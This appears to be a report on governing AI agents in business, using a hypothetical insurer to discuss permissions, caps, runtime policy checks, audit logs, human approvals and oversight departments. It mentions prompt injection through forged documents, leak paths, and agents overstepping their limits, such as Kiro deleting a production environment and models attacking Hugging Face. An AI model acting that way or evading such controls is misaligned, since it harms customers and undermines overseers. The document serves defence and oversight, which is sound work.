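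An agent with read-only access cannot change or delete records, but it can still leak them. IMDA advises against letting an agent write to tables in sensitive databases unless this is strictly necessary, which leaves someone else to make the changes. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, accepts this kind of extra work when it checks where a client's wealth came from. Its agents read tax submissions, property documents and similar papers, then draft a memo. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot decide whether to accept the client. The bank saves time on drafting, but staff still have to validate the memo.

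An allowed-tool list specifies which tools the agent can call, and software rejects any other call. For example, IMDA notes that a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the open web. A firm can also restrict what the agent enters into a tool. If the insurer's payment tool accepts only a claim number and finds the customer's bank account itself, the agent cannot send money to the wrong account, even if a forged document contains instructions to do so. In the Google trial, the agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses, and IMDA suggests a list of permitted sites as one remedy. Someone has to keep these lists current, and they prevent an agent from finishing unusual jobs that need an extra tool.

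Separating test systems from live ones keeps failed experiments from reaching customers. For the insurer's coding agent, this requires separate credentials, separate data and a network with no route to the claims system. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, recommends running OpenClaw in a virtual machine on an isolated network, with strict firewall rules for traffic in both directions. He says far too many users skip this. Even AI developers can get the separation wrong, as Anthropic did in its misconfigured evaluations, so a firm should test it before giving an agent any work in the test system.

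Separation makes tests less realistic. IMDA wants tests to mirror live conditions as closely as possible, but warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world. The insurer would have to build a dummy payment service, invent a set of claims, and update both whenever the real system changes.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

A log doesn't block actions, but without one the firm may be unable to tell which customers an error affected. The systems that carry out the agent's actions should write the log and store it where the agent's credentials don't work. If the agent writes its own log, a fault that causes a wrong payment may also produce a wrong entry. Terminal 3 records every step, including blocked actions, in a ledger that makes tampering evident. Detailed logs take up storage. They may also contain sensitive data that the other limits protect, so the firm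 must restrict who can read them.

### Caps and the exposure they leave

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but an agent can still do serious harm by repeating a permitted action too often. Caps limit the value of each action, the number of actions in a given time, or how long the agent can run before someone renews its session.

The largest possible loss is the number of payments an hour, multiplied by the maximum value of each payment and by the hours before someone stops the agent. Suppose the insurer raises the claims agent's ceiling to £2,000, as its owner wanted, and sets no cap on volume. The agent normally handles 50 claims an hour, but during a fault it could send 600 payments an hour, the most the bank accepts. Staff take three hours to notice and stop it. The figures in this example are assumed.

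| Payments an hour | Maximum payment | Largest loss in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | £2,000 | £3.6 million |
| 600 | £200 | £360,000 |
| 20 | £2,000 | £120,000 |
| 20 | £200 | £12,000 |

One cap divides the exposure by 30 and the other by 10, so together they reduce it by a factor of 300. These exposure figures are upper limits, since a faulty agent might not pay the maximum every time. The payment system should do the counting and apply the caps to all copies of the agent together, because otherwise running a second copy would double the exposure. It should also cap the total paid on each claim, so that several small payments cannot add up to a large one.

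The tight caps delay payouts to some customers. Suppose half of the 240 claims a day below £500 are for £200 or less. The agent can pay these 120 within its limit of 20 an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour day. The other 120 now go to claims handlers, who need 20 hours a day to process them at ten minutes each. That is the work of two or three people.

If a storm raises claims fivefold for one day, 600 small ones arrive and the agent pays 160, which leaves 440 waiting. On each normal day after that, 120 more arrive and the agent can pay 160, so the queue shrinks by only 40 a day and takes 11 working days to clear. If the agent pays the oldest claims first, the longest wait is nearly three working days. Handlers also receive 600 claims between £200 and £500 on the day of the storm, which is 100 hours of work.

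The insurer could handle the small claims by granting a one-day exception that raises the volume cap to 75 an hour. The agent could then pay all 600, but the three-hour exposure would rise to £45,000. For ordinary days, the insurer might prefer to allow 40 payments an hour of up to £500 each. Almost no small claim would wait and none would need a handler, but the three-hour exposure would be £60,000, five times the exposure under the tighter caps. The insurer has to decide whether saving 20 hours of staff work a day is worth putting an extra £48,000 at risk.

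A cap on running time limits how much an unnoticed fault can cost. If the agent's session ends after an hour unless someone renews it, the loss under the tightest caps is at most £4,000. But someone has to be available every hour to check on the agent before renewing the session, and some claims will be half finished when a session ends.

### Checking each action before it runs

Some rules depend on facts that change while the agent works, such as whether the fraud team has just flagged a claim. Unlike a fixed permission, a runtime policy check can account for these changes. When the agent proposes an action, separate software checks it against the firm's rules before allowing it, refusing it or referring it to a person.

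Suppose the claims agent proposes to pay £180 on a motor claim. The software first confirms that the request comes from the registered claims agent and that its credential is still valid. It then looks up the claim in the insurer's records, checks that nobody has already paid or flagged it, and compares the amount with the caps. If these checks pass, the payment goes ahead, although a rule might refer it to a handler if the customer changed bank details yesterday. The software should take these facts from the insurer's records, not from the agent, because an agent that has misread a claim will probably also describe it wrongly.

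*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a check. It refuses any action that the rules do not expressly permit, and it also refuses when the software fails or takes too long to respond. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, checking the insurer's 12,000 daily actions would take two minutes in total, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Refusing by default is a bigger problem, because a fault in the checking software would stop all claims payments until someone repaired it.

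Joshi and colleagues note that US and allied cyber security agencies also recommend checking every tool call an agent makes, not only its permissions when it starts.

### When permitted steps add up to a breach

Even a check on every action can miss a breach if it considers each action separately. Suppose the insurer lets the claims agent read medical reports, which it needs for injury claims, and email repair shops to request missing invoices. While working on a car accident, the agent reads the driver's medical report and then mentions the driver's injuries in an email to the repair shop. It had permission for both steps. Ordinary access control could prevent the leak only by removing one of those permissions, and the agent needs both to do its work.

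Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its path, and argue that many rules can only be applied to a path. In their framework, a policy is a function with four inputs:

probability of a violation = policy(agent, path so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

Access control is a special case that does not depend on the path. A prompt makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate any of them.

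For the insurer, the function might return a 0.1 per cent probability of a leak for an email to a repair shop when the agent has read no medical data, and 5 per cent when it has (assumed figures). If the agent sends 40 emails a day of the second kind, the insurer should expect two leaks a day. It could refer those 40 to a person and let the agent send the others without review. But firms do not yet have a reliable way to obtain such percentages, and the paper lists risk calibration as an open problem. More simply, the insurer could refer every external email the agent writes after reading a medical report, but this would interrupt many harmless ones.

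The same problem can arise between agents. In one of the paper's examples, an information barrier separates a financial institution's advisory agent from its trading agent. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose answer contains related information. Neither agent has broken its own rules, so the firm can detect the breach only by looking at both agents' paths together.

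The paper supports the logic of the argument but reports no experiments, so it does not show how many breaches such checks would catch. According to the paper, a new restriction can also push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. If the check covers email but not the agent's chat tool, blocking an email may only move the leak to chat.

A firm can run a cruder test before deployment that doesn't require tracking paths. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Krebs on Security quotes, warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft. The claims agent already holds customer data and reads outside documents, so adding email would give it all three. The insurer could instead give it a tool that sends only fixed request letters, which the agent can't add text to.

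### Duties, waivers and conflicting rules

Most policy engines check only whether an action is allowed. Joshi and colleagues argue that firms also need to specify what must happen afterwards, who can waive a rule and which rule prevails when two conflict. Their approach is deontic, meaning it represents permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers explicitly, in a form that supports automated reasoning.

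In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the chief information security officer. The system records this duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes. The duty is weaker than a prohibition because the software can block a forbidden installation, but it gives the duty to the agent as a text instruction, which the agent may fail to follow. For important notices, the insurer would do better to have the checking software send the message itself.

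In another example, a company prohibits exporting regulated data but allows an agent to export it with a credential from a named compliance authority. In a plain list of rules, the result of this conflict may depend on which rule comes first. The prototype specifies which rule takes priority and whose credential counts, so an auditor can later see why the export went ahead.

The system can also apply a rule to a whole class of data. If the insurer prohibits an agent from reading health records and later adds physiotherapy reports to that class, the prohibition covers them without anyone rewriting it. This works only if someone classifies the new reports correctly.

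The prototype only simulates credential verification, and its developers have not finished connecting it to the platforms that firms use to run agents. Its log accepts only new entries, but tampering could go unnoticed. The work shows that software can express and apply such rules quickly, but a firm would still have to build much of the protection around it.

### MAS's proposal for financial firms

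MAS's SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) proposal applies the same idea to finance. MAS wrote it with financial institutions and technology companies, for agents that might initiate payments, approve credit or settle insurance claims. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes its four components. The first checks the agent against a register. The second, a controls repository, holds rules from regulation, company policy, product terms and the customer's instructions. A disposition engine then compares the proposed action with those rules, and an audit log records every decision in a tamper-evident form.

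The disposition engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed while flagging it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". The "observe" outcome does not limit the agent, so it suits only actions that staff can undo.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can adopt SAFR in two ways. It can build its agents to produce a record for the check before each action, or put a gateway between existing agents and other systems to intercept the agents' requests. With a gateway, the firm doesn't have to rebuild its agents, but the gateway protects only the connections that pass through it. With either method, the insurer's payment system should reject any request without a recorded decision. Otherwise, the check works only if every agent uses it.

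The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Manulife and others. Neither summary gives figures for the errors the checks prevented or the valid transactions they delayed. SAFR is not regulatory guidance and, according to Baker McKenzie, does not anticipate future guidance either, so a firm cannot assume that adopting it meets MAS's requirements.

### What US banks changed

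In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Reuters relied on unnamed banking and industry sources and did not say which banks adopted which controls. The number of sources varies by claim in the version Hindustan Times published.

Four sources said that banks were limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Four also said that banks were reviewing kill switches and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Two described narrower credentials and test environments isolated from daily operations. Only one source mentioned limits on how long agents can work, and only one mentioned limits on how much work they can do.

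Some of these controls are older than the attack. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported in mid-2025 that BNY's agents already lacked broad access to company information. *Insider*, cash.ch's German version of the Reuters story, adds that many banks had such restrictions before the attack and tightened them in the following months. The attack seems to have sped up work already under way, although unnamed sources are weak evidence of why a bank acted.

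Federal rules gave the banks little specific direction. As Joshi and colleagues point out, US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on model risk in April 2026, but held each institution responsible for governing the systems it left out.

The sources did not name any bank that had suffered a similar incident or give any measure of whether the new controls work. One said the attack had shown that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Another said a bank needs to record which systems each agent accessed, what actions it took and whether a person approved them.

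## Placing human approvals where they work

People still make some decisions after a firm has built its limits into software. The hypothetical insurer's payment system can block any transfer above £500 that lacks an approval, but this helps only if the approver would notice a wrong payment. Since people cannot review everything, a firm has to choose which actions need approval and then check that approvers catch mistakes.

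### Four ways to arrange the reviews

People can approve every action an agent proposes, or only the costly and irreversible ones. They can also review actions in batches before they take effect, or check a sample afterwards. The insurer's three agents take 12,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check one properly (the two minutes and the sample sizes in the table are assumed).

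| Arrangement | Actions checked a day | Staff time a day | What a reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 12,000 | 400 hours (50 reviewers) | Any error |
| Approve the riskiest 5 per cent | 600 | 20 hours (2.5 reviewers) | Errors in those 600 actions |
| Check 60 of the 240 small claims payments while the system holds them overnight | 60 | 2 hours | Faults that affect many of that day's payments |
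| Check 1 per cent of all actions afterwards | 120 | 4 hours | Only a repeat of the error |

Having people approve every action makes sense in an agent's first weeks, because the firm doesn't have to predict which actions are risky and gets a complete record of what the agent proposed and what people changed. An agent that takes ten actions a day could stay under this arrangement permanently, but at the insurer's volume, the 50 reviewers would spend most of their time on routine requests.

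Approving only the riskiest actions takes far less staff time, but it works only if actions are sorted correctly. If someone wrongly classes an action as routine, no reviewer sees it. Small errors can also add up, as with the faulty excess rule. Hard cases take longer than the two-minute average. Suppose the 600 actions include the 160 daily payments above £500, and each of those takes ten minutes to check. The payments would then take almost 27 hours and the other 440 actions nearly 15, so the insurer would need just over five reviewers instead of 2.5.

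A reviewer who checks 60 similar payments in a batch can spot a pattern that no single payment reveals, such as an excess missing from all of them. The reviewer can also do the work at a set time instead of being interrupted all day. Batches suit only actions that can wait, and a button that approves the whole batch makes it easy to stop reading each item.

Reviewing actions afterwards causes no delay and suits actions that staff can undo. It finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If the agents get one action in 1,000 wrong, they make 12 errors a day, and a random 1 per cent sample of their actions will include an error about every eight days.

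The insurer would probably use all four. It could approve each action a new agent takes for two weeks, then approve large payments one by one, hold small payments for an afternoon check and sample the password resets. Unusual actions should also go to a person. One of IMDA's examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask.

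Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them, run commands or make network requests. A user can permanently approve a type of command within a project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command matches the approved pattern but looks riskier. Users can loosen the settings for low-risk work, such as a prototype with no live credentials.

### Why reviewers approve mistakes

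Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Sending fewer requests may help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who trusts the agent too much may approve a wrong payment even when rested.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users to approve most actions. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so a careful user would also have accepted nearly all of them. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented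 for approval. A plan offers a real choice about how to do the work, which may be why people read it. Some rejections, however, must reflect taste rather than an error in the plan.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules approved almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

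People tend to let an agent run with less approval as they gain experience. Blockchain News, citing a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

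These figures do not measure how many dangerous requests people miss, because nobody counted the dangerous requests. Anthropic measured this in a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

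Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace manual approval with a software check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than an employee would. The people who reach a fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest, which would explain part of the decline. But even if employees caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

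A full-time reviewer at the insurer would handle 240 requests a day and reach the fiftieth after 100 minutes. If six of the 600 daily requests were wrong and the reviewers caught them at the testers' overall rate, 20 hours of review would stop fewer than one error a day. The insurer could move reviewers to other work after 40 requests, although the study did not test whether a break restores attention.

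Software can take over many routine approvals, but it makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such reviews can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. In his view, the policies then legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject if a person is nominally in control. The agency and its supplier can also escape responsibility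 for any harm the tool causes.

The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose one in ten of the claims agent's refusals is wrong, and the insurer considers this too many to let the agent act alone. It deploys the agent but requires a handler to approve each refusal. If the handler approves nearly all of them, customers are hardly better off than if the agent acted alone, and the insurer can now blame the handler for the mistakes.

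One reply is that a firm can design its checkpoints and measure how well they work. It can decide how many requests each reviewer receives and with what information, and test how many errors the reviewer catches. The Claude Code figures give this some support, since people who accept almost every command do push back on plans. If the handler catches 80 per cent of the wrong refusals, the error rate falls from ten in 100 to two, but if the handler catches only 10 per cent, it falls to nine.

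Green himself allows for such evidence. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all, show empirically that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. He and the defenders of checkpoints therefore disagree mainly about what to do before the evidence exists. Until a test shows how many errors the handlers catch, the insurer has good reason to follow Green and assess the agent as if nobody reviewed its refusals. Some checkpoints will never pass such a test because the reviewer has nothing to check the proposal against, as with the advice on oil wells at ExxonMobil. A firm should not count approval at these checkpoints as a safeguard.

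### Requests that a person can judge

IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short, leave out long logs and raw data, and make the risk clear. For a claims payment, the insurer might show the amount, the type of damage, the excess and a warning that the customer changed bank details yesterday. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score where it helps. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so the insurer should take the facts in the request from its own records.

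A yes or no from the reviewer is enough for access to a database, but when an agent presents a plan, editing it may be more productive. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting. If 30 of the insurer's 600 daily requests needed a written reason, and each took two extra minutes, the rule would add an hour of work a day.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. IMDA gives the example of someone who has an agent write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. Training should cover common ways agents fail, such as relying on an outdated policy. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to recognise when its agents may have misread an unusual career path or had too little data on a candidate. Recruiters and hiring managers see the agent's scores and reasons, and they make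 the decisions at shortlisting and final selection.

The X0PA case includes no figures on how often recruiters disagree with the agents. A recruiter who sees a score first may also look for reasons to agree with it. The insurer could test for this by asking handlers to assess some claims before they see the agent's proposal.

IMDA recommends that firms use measurements to audit their reviewers. A very short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. If handlers approve large payments in a median of six seconds when a proper check takes ten minutes, they are not reading the documents. Handlers also answer easy requests quickly, so the insurer should compare times only among requests of the same type.

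Another of IMDA's methods is to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The comparison is fair only if the insurer assigns requests at random, because otherwise one handler may receive easier claims. The comparison also won't reveal a problem when the whole team has stopped paying attention.

### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is harder to interpret than it looks. IMDA says a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a good agent also gives reviewers little to reject. Leaving aside correct proposals that reviewers reject by mistake, the relationship is:

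override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Very different situations can therefore produce the same figure. In this example, which uses only assumed figures, the reviewers see 600 proposals a day.

| | Good agent, attentive reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 7.5 (1.25 per cent) | 60 (10 per cent) |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
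| Overrides | 6 (1 per cent) | 6 (1 per cent) |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1.5 | 54 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell which column describes the firm. To find out, the monitoring department can insert requests that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Planting five of these errors a day for 20 working days would give the insurer 100 results. If reviewers rejected 80, the true detection rate would be between about 71 and 87 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they rejected ten, it would be between about 6 and 17 per cent. The insurer can then divide the override rate by the detection rate to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

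The payment system must refuse every planted request, even if a reviewer approves it. The errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes. A £1 million payment for a cracked windscreen would be so easy to catch that it would make the reviewers look better than they are. A duplicate invoice with a new date would be a fairer test. Reviewers should know that the department plants errors, but not when. If the department punished reviewers for a single miss, they might reject anything doubtful and delay payments to honest customers. Five extra requests a day take only ten minutes to review, though someone also has to write them.

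The detection rate also affects whether an agent's record justifies more autonomy. The upper limit of about 3/n on the true error rate, after n proposals without a serious error, assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). At a detection rate of 10 per cent, 3,000 proposals in which reviewers found no serious error are consistent with one serious error in every 100. The insurer could raise the claims agent's ceiling because of a clean record that mostly reflects the handlers' inattention.

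### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors (story reproduced in SoylentNews, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

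Amazon was also encouraging its engineers to use these tools, with a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Futurism, which cites earlier Financial Times reporting. If a firm meets such a target, a rule that covers every AI-assisted change may soon cover most changes. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a validation burden, in which AI produces work faster than people can review it.

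The insurer can estimate this burden for its own engineers. Suppose they make 300 AI-assisted changes a week and a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 100 hours a week, or half the working time of five senior engineers. If 30 of those changes affect the live claims system and only those need a senior reviewer, the reviews would take ten hours.

Amazon disputes much of the reporting. In its public statement, it says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to its own systems, which let a user's mistake affect more than it should have. It also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg,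 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

The evidence doesn't fully settle the dispute. Amazon knows more about the causes than outsiders do, but it sells AI tools and has a reason to play down their role. Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which said it had seen both versions of the internal document and reported that someone removed a reference to generative AI before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. If those checks applied to every change in these systems, Amazon could have tightened its approvals without adding an AI-specific rule.

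Choosing which changes need human approval based on the system they affect is also the better design, because it puts senior engineers where an error would do the most harm and nobody has to establish how much of a change came from an AI tool. Amazon has acknowledged a requirement of this kind in its cloud division, AWS. According to the Financial Times, engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

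According to Amazon, an engineer was already between the AI tool and the live system in the March incident, and acted on the tool's advice. A second engineer might have caught the error, but only by checking the advice against something more current than the wiki. A sign-off that covers only the code would probably have missed it.

Amazon later changed how it describes the engineer's job. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published a memo in which senior engineers call measures such as the adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed". They warn that these measures can lead to bad outcomes if teams treat them as targets, but they also write that the measures correlate well with results for now, and they urge colleagues to take up AI as soon as possible. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports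 that the revised guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses.

Override rates carry the same risk. If the insurer told its handlers to reject at least 3 per cent of proposals, they could meet the target by rejecting correct ones, and the department could no longer use the rate to judge the agent. Handlers can't meet a target for catching planted errors this way if the department also counts the correct proposals they reject. The department would still have to change the planted errors regularly so that handlers don't learn to recognise them.

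## Setting up the department and giving it authority

A firm can use a charter, a short document in which the board or chief executive gives the monitoring department its duties and powers, to settle in advance who prevails when the department and a manager disagree. Suppose the hypothetical insurer plants errors for a month and finds that its handlers catch only one wrong payment in ten. The monitoring department wants to lower the AI claims agent's payment ceiling that afternoon, but the head of claims has a backlog and refuses. If nobody has decided beforehand whose view prevails, the more senior of the two will probably win.

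### What the charter must settle

The charter should first give the department authority over every agent within the policy's scope. A business unit that thinks its system falls outside the charter should have to ask, because otherwise the unit decides for itself whether anyone oversees the system. If the department uses an agent to read logs, another team should have the power to stop it.

The department also needs to be able to read logs, permissions and tool settings without asking an agent's owner for a copy. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) repeats a warning from earlier research that risk managers may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Even an honest weekly summary of an agent's errors from the claims division would leave out the errors the division had failed to notice.

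The department needs the power both to refuse a deployment and to stop a live agent. It needs to be able to stop agents because an approved one can begin to fail after a model update, and to refuse them because it might otherwise first hear of an agent when hundreds of customers already depend on it. The charter should also set a deadline for decisions on new agents, because owners who wait months for an answer will look for a way around the department. If the department misses the deadline, the request should go to a more senior person rather than be approved automatically.

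Quick decisions matter more once an agent is live. Under the looser caps considered earlier, a faulty claims agent could pay out £60,000 in the three hours it might take to find a director on a Saturday. If the person on duty can suspend it 15 minutes after the fault begins, the insurer loses at most £5,000. Stopping the agent needlessly for three hours on an ordinary weekday would delay about 90 small payments. The insurer should therefore let one person stop the agent without asking permission, and require two people to agree before it restarts.

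A department with this power may use it too often, because it takes the blame for losses but gets little credit when customers receive their money quickly. The charter can reduce this bias by requiring the department to report what each stop cost, including stops that proved unnecessary. The head of the department should also review each suspension by the next working day.

The reporting line determines who appoints the head of the department, sets the head's pay and can dismiss them. Nobody with these powers should run the agents that the department oversees. Schuett recommends that an AI developer's chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters because the board can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit ahead of safety.

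The claims division should not control the department's budget either, since it could cut funding in response to an unwelcome decision. The budget has to pay for enough staff to cover the promised hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each works 44 weeks a year, the department needs five people for this job alone, without allowing for sick leave. A firm that pays for three should not promise round-the-clock cover unless another team shares the work. In its draft guidelines, MAS expected firms to review regularly whether their AI teams had enough capacity, according to Mondaq.

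Finally, the charter names who may overrule the department. A chief executive may have good reason to overrule it, for example when customers need emergency payments after a flood. The chief executive should record the reason, an end date and any extra safeguards, and send the record to the board's risk committee. The department should record its objection, and nobody should ask it to sign an approval it does not support. The chief executive's record should also identify the version of the policy in force, as each log entry does in the prototype by Joshi and colleagues. Otherwise, a later reader may be unable to tell whether the policy allowed the decision.

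### Four places to put the department

A firm can place the department in information security, in risk or compliance, in the engineering group that builds the agents, or in a separate AI safety team.

| Home | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Understands credentials, logs and attacks; may not recognise a wrong claims decision | Usually separate from the business that gains from the agent, but operates some of the controls itself | Often works at night and can revoke credentials at once |
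| Risk or compliance | Knows the law and the firm's risk limits; may not understand how agents work | Strong if it has its own line to the board | Slow outside office hours unless it pays for a duty rota |
| Engineering group | Knows the agent's design best | Weak, because it would be checking its own work against its own deadlines | Fastest at finding and repairing technical faults |
| Separate AI safety team | Understands how models fail; may know little about claims or payments | Depends on who appoints and pays its head | Depends on its size and whether it has the credentials to stop an agent |

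Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, advises big technology companies to widen the duties of their existing risk team rather than create a new one for AI. A separate team seems attractive because its staff would have no other job, but it could leave everyone less sure who is responsible. Medium-sized research labs usually had no risk team when he wrote, so they would have to create one or give the work to people elsewhere. He also advises against giving it to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because they rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk.

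The existing risk teams at those companies mostly dealt with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. He also reports the criticism that risk managers often lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee. A firm that follows his advice therefore has to hire or train people who can read an agent's logs and tell when an engineer's explanation does not match them.

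The Business Times reports that MAS's final guidelines also let a financial firm rely on existing structures if they provide adequate oversight and coordinate the different functions. The firm does not need to set up an AI committee solely to meet MAS's expectations. The draft had proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for firms with material AI risk. A small firm with two low-risk agents could probably manage with a regular item on its risk committee's agenda. But if that committee meets only once a month, the firm also has to give someone the job of stopping an agent between meetings, including at night and on weekends.

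The insurer would probably do best to put the department in its risk function, with a few technical staff, because a team that reports to the wrong person is hard to make independent later. For a fast response, the department can rely on the security desk, which already works at night. The desk would use the department's authority to stop an agent, and the department would decide what happens next.

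### When responsibility falls between teams

If security and risk teams divide the work, each may rely on the other to do it. Schuett adapts the three lines model to AI developers partly to prevent such gaps. The first line consists of the managers of individual AI products or, at research labs, the senior researchers who lead projects. They answer to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility at that level because two executives may each feel less responsible. The second line consists of the risk, legal and compliance teams, and the third is internal audit.

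Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring that the firm complies with the law, and in the second if it only advises and has no power to decide. By the same test, the monitoring department is partly in the first line because it has the power to stop agents. It therefore can't give an independent opinion on whether it has used that power well, so internal audit has to give one.

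Schuett describes three ways that gaps in risk coverage can arise. A risk may have no owner, two teams may each assume that the other deals with it, or the person responsible may lack the expertise, information or time. Schuett quotes two earlier critics of the three lines model, who wrote that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A common objection to the model is that it makes such gaps worse by giving everyone a false sense of security.

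Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with agents in financial services. The product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When someone challenges a decision, none of the three can reconstruct who authorised it.

The faulty excess rule shows how this could happen at the insurer. The engineers test whether the new code runs, the claims managers look for unusually large payments, and the department checks that no payment exceeds the agent's ceiling. All three do their jobs, but the agent still overpays because nobody is responsible for checking that an ordinary payment is correct.

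To find such gaps, the insurer can list the ways each agent could fail and, beside each one, name the person responsible and the records they will check. The list would have shown that nobody was responsible for "wrong amount on a normal claim." If two people are named for the same failure, one should become the owner. The other can keep checking when the possible harm is severe, since Schuett argues that firms facing catastrophic risks should accept some duplicated work to avoid a gap.

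The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75 per cent of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 88 per cent said the same. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he acknowledges that his case for it rests largely on plausibility. He expects it to uncover some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, though a list of names might also do that at a lower cost.

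### What the rules require of the people in charge

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. High-risk is a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment and credit scoring. If the insurer's claims agent fell into this category, the overseer would need to understand claims, know how the agent tends to fail, be able to block a payment, and have enough time for the work.

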